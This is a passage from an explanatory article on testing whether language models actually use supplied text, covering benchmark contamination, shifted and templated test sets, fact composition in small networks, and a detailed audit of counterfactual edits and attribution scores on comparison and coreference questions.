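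The study also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA fell from 98.6 to 14.2 per cent, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. These figures do not show how many answers it had recalled. Since 14.6 per cent of the OpenBookQA questions had not leaked, a score of 14.2 means it answered about 97 per cent of those correctly. It may have known the answers to most of the leaked questions too, or it may have memorised the other 14.6 per cent without reproducing them exactly.

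Developers can check for contamination directly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, searched all the models' training data for runs of eight words or word pieces that also occur in 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any part of the data matched, and it removed matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. But a small share can be misleading, because a few documents among millions could contain an entire benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also points out that removing exact matches leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic questions modelled on the originals.

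### Substitutes for a known shift

Testers who can't inspect the training data can still write questions that are unlikely to be in it. The four main ways to do this each exclude something different.

| Substitute | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Recall of the exact question | The fact may be old, and the model may know it |
| Invented people, places and values | Recall of the particular facts | The names may be hard to process, and the type of question may be familiar |
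| New questions from a template | Recall of earlier answers | The model may have learned the template |
| New combinations of known facts | Recall of the answer to the whole question | A direct association between the first and last entity may be enough |

A question about an event after a model's training cutoff is a better test of whether the model reads a supplied article than a newly written question such as "Where was Leo Strauss born?", which any recent model could answer from memory. Its value does not last, however. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that websites and other datasets quickly copy new benchmarks, which then end up in the next models' training data.

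Invented names stay useful for longer because testers can keep producing new ones, as MemoReason does with its fictitious documents. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how much real names help. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, an online database, such as one linking the film *Jaws* to its director and then to the director's birth year. They put each chain in a prompt with 16 decoy chains, using either invented or real names. With their reasoning modes switched off, three large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 4 to 29 per cent of six-fact questions correctly with invented names and 36 to 71 per cent with real ones.

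Memory probably accounts for much of the difference, but real names may also make the decoys easier to rule out. Testing with only real names would therefore overestimate how well these models follow a long chain of facts in the context.

Templates can produce unlimited questions, but results from one template may not apply to another. Detkov and colleagues also generated random networks of 50 to 60 points, listed their links in the prompt, and asked for a point exactly two links from a given one. The same three models answered 9 to 40 per cent of these questions correctly, although they had answered every two-fact question about invented entities correctly. Both tasks involve two steps through supplied information, but the network task may be harder because the model must also check that the two points have no direct link, rather than just follow two named relations.

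Another way to regenerate a question is to make a small change to a familiar task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. The same method would work for questions about documents, but the changed versions may also be harder. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity, a tester would need scores from people or models that had never seen the originals.

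### New combinations of known facts

A model may know two facts and still fail to combine them. Detkov and colleagues first checked that each model could answer a separate question about each fact in a chain. They excluded chains where Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or where one entity's name contains the name of a later entity. When the prompt did not include the facts and the models did not write out their reasoning, the three models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of questions that required two facts and at most 12 per cent of those that required four or more.

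In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the cause by training small networks from scratch, so they knew exactly which combinations of facts were new. Their artificial data contained 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, such as "entity 1, relation 5, entity 9". They trained an eight-layer network on every fact separately, but the two-hop questions in its training data used only 95 per cent of the facts. They then tested it on four kinds of new two-hop questions. They also tested a looped network, which passes its activations through the same layers twice.

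| First fact occurred in two-hop training | Second fact occurred in two-hop training | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds | 100% |
| No | Yes | Mostly succeeds | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The result depended on the second fact. The team's explanation is that the network looks up a single fact in its lower layers, and the upper layers only turn the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. They can do this only for facts that appeared second in two-hop questions during training.

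Several experiments support this explanation. Replacing the activation for the bridge entity with one from a different fact about the same entity usually left a fully trained network's answer unchanged, so the first hop worked. For single facts, a linear function could predict the final layer's activations from those of layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers added little. Training the upper layers further on the remaining facts, without new two-hop questions, also greatly improved the scores that had been near chance. The explanation fits the finding by Biran and colleagues that copying activations from later layers into earlier ones can correct LLaMA models' wrong answers to two-hop questions.

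Looping the network lets the second pass use the lookup the first pass has learned. Looping helped less with ordinary-language questions based on Wikidata. When neither fact had appeared in two-hop training, looped GPT-style and Llama-style networks scored 66 and 62 per cent respectively.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran a harder test, using questions whose bridge entity had not occurred in any two-hop training example. Standard and looped networks answered almost none of them. A new design that passes the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were an input word did almost perfectly in two of its three versions, but only when the training objective covered the answer alone. When the network was trained to predict every word, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

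Supplying the facts in the prompt does not always help small models. In the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, the best models with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 per cent, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested combined two supplied facts perfectly among 16 decoy chains, so the failure is not a general limit of language models.

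Nobody outside the developer knows which facts appeared as the second step of a question in a commercial model's training data. A test that uses only popular films and famous directors may therefore repeat combinations that appeared in training. Including obscure facts that the model can still state separately makes such repetition less likely.

### Choosing a shifted test set

A tester who wants to know whether a model uses particular information can choose a new test set in the following way:

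1. Name the suspected shortcut and the information that the model should use instead. For the Strauss question, these are nearness to "born" and the sentences that connect the book to Strauss and Strauss to his birthplace.
2. Change as little else as possible. Keep the instruction, answer format and passage length the same, and write the new questions by the same procedure as the old ones.
3. Run the shortcut by itself on both sets. If always choosing the nearest place name scores 95 per cent on the old set and 93 on the new one, the new set cannot reveal reliance on it.
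4. Have people answer a sample of both sets. If they lose as much as the model does, the new questions are probably harder or less clear.
5. Check for prior exposure. Search for the questions online, and ask the model to answer them without the context. For multi-hop questions, also confirm that it can answer a question about each fact separately.
6. Within each set, report accuracy separately for questions that the shortcut solves and questions that it doesn't, with the number of questions in each group. This is what distinguishes models A and B above.
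7. If accuracy is much lower when the shortcut fails, edit some of those passages so that the shortcut works, without changing the correct answer. In the Strauss passage, that means moving the other place name further from "born". If the model's answers then become correct, the shortcut caused the errors.

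## A complete audit of comparison and coreference questions

The tests described so far can disagree when applied to the same model. They did in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, where Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein combined counterfactual edits, attribution scores and unfamiliar wording. Their five models, RoBERTa-large and four sizes of BERT, are tiny by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The audit is still instructive, partly because readers can use the published figures to make checks that the team did not report.

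### Data and edits

The coreference questions came from Quoref, whose writers had to write questions that require working out what a pronoun or similar phrase refers to. Quoref has about 20,000 training questions and 2,400 validation questions. The comparison questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The team kept those containing a comparative word, about 23,000 for training and 3,000 for validation. For comparison questions, the models usually saw only the two or three supporting sentences, so they did not have to search for them.

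The team tested only the last of the three reasoning steps for each question type, which is comparing the dates or resolving the reference. A model that does this correctly must already have interpreted the question, and the names in the question usually match those in the context exactly.

The comparison edits replace one word in the question. For example, changing "earlier" to "later" in "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" changes the answer to *Blind Shaft*. The sample contained only six comparison expressions ("earlier", "later", "first", "more recently", "older" and "younger"), so the team could choose a replacement for each by hand.

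The coreference edits change the passage. In one original, the composer Górecki mentions his aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. The edit adds a nephew of Górecki's called Mike Wazowski just before the statement that "he" had an aunt in Auschwitz, so the answer becomes Wazowski. Górecki's name stays in the passage, so a model that always picks the person mentioned most often cannot get both versions right. The team wrote 100 edits of this kind.

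The table gives F1 on the original and edited questions. The "new wording" column is for comparison expressions that did not occur in training.

| Model | Comparison: original | Edited | New wording | Coreference: original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
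| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

### Familiar wording

Four of the five models lost less than 7 points when the comparison word changed, while every model lost more than 21 points on coreference. If F1 is treated as the share of right answers, RoBERTa-large got both versions right for at least 98 per cent of comparison pairs but only 63 to 71 per cent of coreference pairs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that most of the models follow the expected steps for comparison but not for coreference.

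The coreference edits are rougher than the comparison edits. They use the name of a cartoon monster, Mike Wazowski, and the example printed in the paper misspells Auschwitz, which would make the passage harder to match with the question. The paper gives no human scores on the edited passages. However, people lost only about 7 points on edited Quoref questions in a study by Gardner and colleagues, so awkward edits probably don't explain drops of 21 to 43 points. The printed example is also easier in one way, because the new name comes just before "he" and a model that picks the nearest name would answer correctly without resolving the pronoun.

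BERT-small's loss on comparison has a simple explanation. It gave exactly the right answer to 87 per cent of the original questions with "earlier", "first" or "older", but to only 28 per cent of the others. It apparently tended to choose whatever had the earlier date, regardless of the question. Those three words were 2.1 times as common in the training data as the other three expressions, or about 68 per cent of the total. If the test questions had the same mix, the expected scores would be

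original: 0.68 × 87 + 0.32 × 28 = 68 per cent

edited: 0.32 × 87 + 0.68 × 28 = 47 per cent.

These are very close to the reported 68.2 and 45.3. The swap lowered the score because it turned most of the questions into the kind BERT-small already got wrong.

### Unfamiliar wording

A person who can compare ages should understand "more junior" as well as "younger", so the team replaced the comparison words with opposites that were missing from the training data, such as "more junior" for "older". RoBERTa-large's score fell to 77.2. Guessing between the two candidates named in each question would score about 50. After subtracting 50 from each score, RoBERTa-large's score on these edits was 56 per cent of its score on the edits with familiar words. For BERT-base, the figure was 19 per cent.

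The paper's summary describes a considerable drop for all models. BERT-small did drop from its 68.2 on the original questions, but it scored higher with the new words (57.1) than with the familiar replacements (45.3). The new words may just have weakened its tendency to choose the earlier date, which would move its score towards 50, so the higher score doesn't mean that it understood them.

The list of new words also wrongly gives "less recently" as the opposite of "first" and as one of three opposites of "earlier". "Which film came out less recently?" has the same answer as "Which film came out first?" If the team switched the expected answer for these questions, as it did for the others, the scoring would penalize models that read them correctly and reward models that connected "recently" with the later date. Other replacements, such as "more old", are not normal English.

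The fall to 77.2 therefore shows that RoBERTa-large was sensitive to wording, but faulty questions may have caused some of the fall. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models learned specific word patterns instead of the general principle of comparison. Human scores on the same questions would show how much of the fall supports that conclusion.

Adding text had a smaller effect. When the models received full paragraphs instead of only the supporting sentences, RoBERTa-large's score on the edits with familiar words fell from 98.9 to 96.4. BERT-medium's score fell the most, from 96.5 to 86.3.

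### The alignment score

The team next checked whether attribution scores agreed with the edits. For each question, it compared the scores of two groups of tokens:

- In comparison questions, the first group is the comparison expression. The second is the rest of the question, without the verbs and the things being compared. In the film question, this means comparing "earlier" with words such as "which", "film" and "or".
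- In coreference questions, the first group is every mention of the relevant person in the context, such as "Barack Obama" and "he". The second is the rest of the context, without words that also occur in the question.

The edit and the attribution method align on a question if the model answers both versions correctly and the first group has a significantly higher average score (one-tailed t-test, p = 0.05). The paper defines the alignment score as the proportion of instances in the dataset that meet both conditions.

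The published scores cannot follow that definition. BERT-small answered at most 45.3 per cent of the edited comparison questions correctly, yet one of its alignment scores is 86.3 per cent. The scores must instead be

alignment score = P(first group scores significantly higher | both versions answered correctly).

The team measured each token's influence on where the answer starts, using integrated gradients and occlusion with a mask token as the baseline for both. For integrated gradients, it combined each token's numbers by taking the length of their vector (the L2 norm). As a check, it divided the tokens into random groups, between which the t-test should find a difference about 5 per cent of the time. The rate was 5.2 to 7.3 per cent with the L2 norm, compared with 11.3 to 28.9 per cent for the other ways of combining the numbers. For occlusion, it was 5.6 to 8.2 per cent.

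The table gives the alignment scores in per cent.

| Model | Comparison: integrated gradients | Comparison: occlusion | Coreference: integrated gradients | Coreference: occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

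Larger models generally score lower by integrated gradients and higher by occlusion. Someone who used only integrated gradients would conclude that BERT-small relies more on the right words than RoBERTa-large does, but would conclude the opposite from occlusion alone.

The coreference scores come from few examples. BERT-small's two scores are multiples of one sixth, and it answered fewer than 30 of the 100 edited questions correctly, so its scores come from at most 24 pairs.

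### Testing the two explanations

Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. One is that integrated gradients does not reliably capture how these models reach their answers, and that occlusion captures this better. The other is that integrated gradients is accurate, and relying heavily on the expected words is harmful.

The edits provide some evidence for the first explanation. The alignment scores for comparison questions include only those where the model correctly changed its answer when the comparison word changed, so the word influenced every answer, whatever the model's size. Scores of about 34 per cent for the two largest models suggest that integrated gradients often missed this influence, although an influential word need not score higher than its neighbours.

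Occlusion's 16.3 per cent for BERT-small may accurately reflect the effect of masking a word, rather than being a similar failure. If BERT-small chooses the earlier date by default, masking "earlier" will leave its answer unchanged, although replacing the word with "later" may reverse it. A tester could check this by calculating the alignment score separately for the two words. If the model has this default, the score should be much higher for "later", because masking that word would return the model to its default answer.

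Other experiments confirm that integrated gradients can miss important words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented tokens in the training data of BERT text classifiers so that the tokens determined the correct label. The classifiers were almost always right on test examples containing the tokens, while classifiers trained on data without the tokens scored 50 per cent, so the tokens must have determined the predictions.

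The team then measured what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. For integrated gradients with a mask baseline, the share ranged from 0.27 to 0.99, depending on the dataset, the kind of shortcut and the output being explained. For the length of the plain gradient, it ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. Integrated gradients can also highlight a word that has no effect when changed, as it did with "documentary" in the film example from Ye and colleagues.

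These results make the first explanation plausible, but they do not explain why the problem would get worse in larger models. Bastings and colleagues also combined the numbers for each token with a dot product instead of the L2 norm. A direct test would be to plant tokens in the training data of all five question-answering models and repeat both attribution methods exactly as in the audit.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues cite BERT-small's scores of 87 and 28 per cent in support of the second explanation, and suggest that the model's reliance on frequent words such as "earlier" could be a fault. But a model that ignored the comparison word and always chose the earlier date would score 100 and 0 per cent, a more extreme version of the same pattern. The scores are therefore at least as consistent with BERT-small relying too little on the word as with it relying too much.

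BERT-base also fits the second explanation poorly. It scored 83.8 per cent by integrated gradients and BERT-large scored 34.1, yet their F1 scores differed by less than 2 points on both versions of the questions. The results on unfamiliar wording give the explanation some support, because the two models with low scores by integrated gradients did best. But those are also the two largest models, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of reliance on particular words.

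Even perfect agreement between edits and attribution scores would not show that a model understands comparison regardless of wording. A model that had only memorised one rule for "earlier" and another for "later" would also pass the swaps, and any accurate attribution method would give those words high scores. Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat high alignment as evidence that a model performs the expected reasoning steps, but it only supports the narrower claim that the answer depends on the expected words.

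The swaps also leave the dates unchanged. A model that had memorized the release dates of real films could pass without using the dates in the context. Exchanging the two dates while keeping the question the same would test for this.

### What the coreference models did instead

The models did well on the original coreference questions. To look for an explanation, Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a simple rule. It picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then picks a name of the right type from that sentence, such as a person's name for a "who" question. The rule scored 21.5 F1 on the coreference data. Choosing the sentence by its meaning or position scored lower.

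BERT-small scored 50.9 on Quoref's validation questions and RoBERTa-large scored 82.1, so the rule doesn't explain most of their success. The models may combine several shortcuts, use one that nobody has thought of, or resolve some references properly. A model's total score also doesn't show whether the model uses the rule on the questions that the rule solves. To find out, a tester could compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest, and count how often its wrong answers match the rule's.

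In a companion study, *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) replaced every pronoun in the Quoref passages with a random string of the same length. A fine-tuned BERT-base model still answered 55 per cent of the validation questions correctly, compared with 65.6 per cent when the pronouns were intact. Most of its correct answers therefore did not need the pronouns. But a random string in place of "he" still marks where a person should be, so a reader might guess whom it stands for.

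The same study shows that a probe's score may reveal little about how well a model answers questions. The team trained two question-answering models on Quoref, updating the whole network in one and only the final layer in the other. The first scored 69.5 F1 on the questions and the second 10.2. Yet probes for coreference did almost equally well on both, at 83.1 and 81.7.

One reason is that the probe's own test was easy to pass. A classifier that labelled every pair of phrases as referring to different things would have been right 78.3 per cent of the time. When the team looked only at pairs that refer to the same thing, the differences between encoders were much larger.

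### Reading combined results

| Combined result | What may be concluded | Which test to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Passes edits but fails on new wording | The answer depends on the edited information when the wording is familiar. The model may have a rule for each word, or may not know the new words. | Ask the model what the new words mean, and have people answer the same questions. Then change the dates and keep the wording. |
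| Right answer survives deletion | The model did not need the deleted text for that question. It may still use the text when it is present. | Check for memory and duplicate evidence. Then edit the text so that the right answer changes. |
| Scores and edits disagree | If the edit is sound, its result holds for that change. The score may be wrong, or may measure removal instead of replacement. | Replace the word instead of masking it. Then plant a cue of known importance in the same model and see which method finds it. |
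| Readable inside but without effect | The information is present in the activations. Nothing yet shows that the answer depends on it in that form. | Exchange the activations between two prompts that differ only in this information, at several layers and with matched controls. |

### A design for a current large language model

The steps below are a proposed design, not a report of results. They adapt the audit to a model that generates its answers and may reason in writing first.

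*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions from memory, such as which of two rivers is longer. It asked about each pair in twelve ways, using six wordings (three for the larger item and three for the smaller) and both orders of the names. The order of the names was the strongest shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often. If an audit always named the two films in the same order, readers could mistake this position bias for comparison.

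1. Write 400 comparison passages about invented films, and confirm that the model cannot answer without them. Let half of the passages and, independently, half of the questions name the earlier film first. Ask each question with "earlier" and with "later". If the model gets both right for about 90 per cent of the passages, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.
2. Write 400 coreference passages in which one word decides the answer. An example is "Tomas Verrin met Clara Orsk in Lisbon. He was born in Lund", with the question "Who was born in Lund?" Changing "He" to "She" changes the answer from Verrin to Orsk. Always choosing the first name, or the one nearest to the pronoun, gets only one version right. Vary which person comes first.
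3. Have people who did not write the questions answer a sample of every version, and discard unclear ones before testing the model.
4. Run both versions several times, with written reasoning on and off, and report the share of pairs with two right answers. In separate tests, exchange the two dates, add a third film, delete a date (so that the model should decline to answer) and use new comparison expressions. Lehmann and colleagues found that reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points, but that the models often seemed to choose an answer before recalling any numbers. The tester should therefore not treat the written reasoning as proof that the model compared the dates.
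5. Score the influence of the comparison word, the dates and the pronoun. Occlusion can do this without access to gradients, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Replace each word with its opposite as well as masking it, in case the model has a default answer. If the model reasons first, use a method that follows influence through the written steps, such as the one from Walker and Ewetz.
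6. Before relying on any attribution method, fine-tune a copy of the model on data with a planted cue and check that the method finds it. This matters especially for integrated gradients. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, point out that it explains a single output number, such as the score of one token, although a large language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In tests reported in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), the quality of integrated gradients also depended on the task. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its combined faithfulness score was 61.6 for SQuAD 2.0 but only 14.6 for recalling facts and 11.1 for judging sentiment, where higher is better.
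7. If the model's weights are available, exchange activations between the "earlier" and "later" versions of a question and see whether the answer switches. As a control, do the same with a pair of questions that differ in some irrelevant word.

A tester who can reach the model only through an online service can still do the first four steps. If the service does not return probabilities, the tester can estimate influence in the fifth step by counting how often the answer changes over repeated runs.
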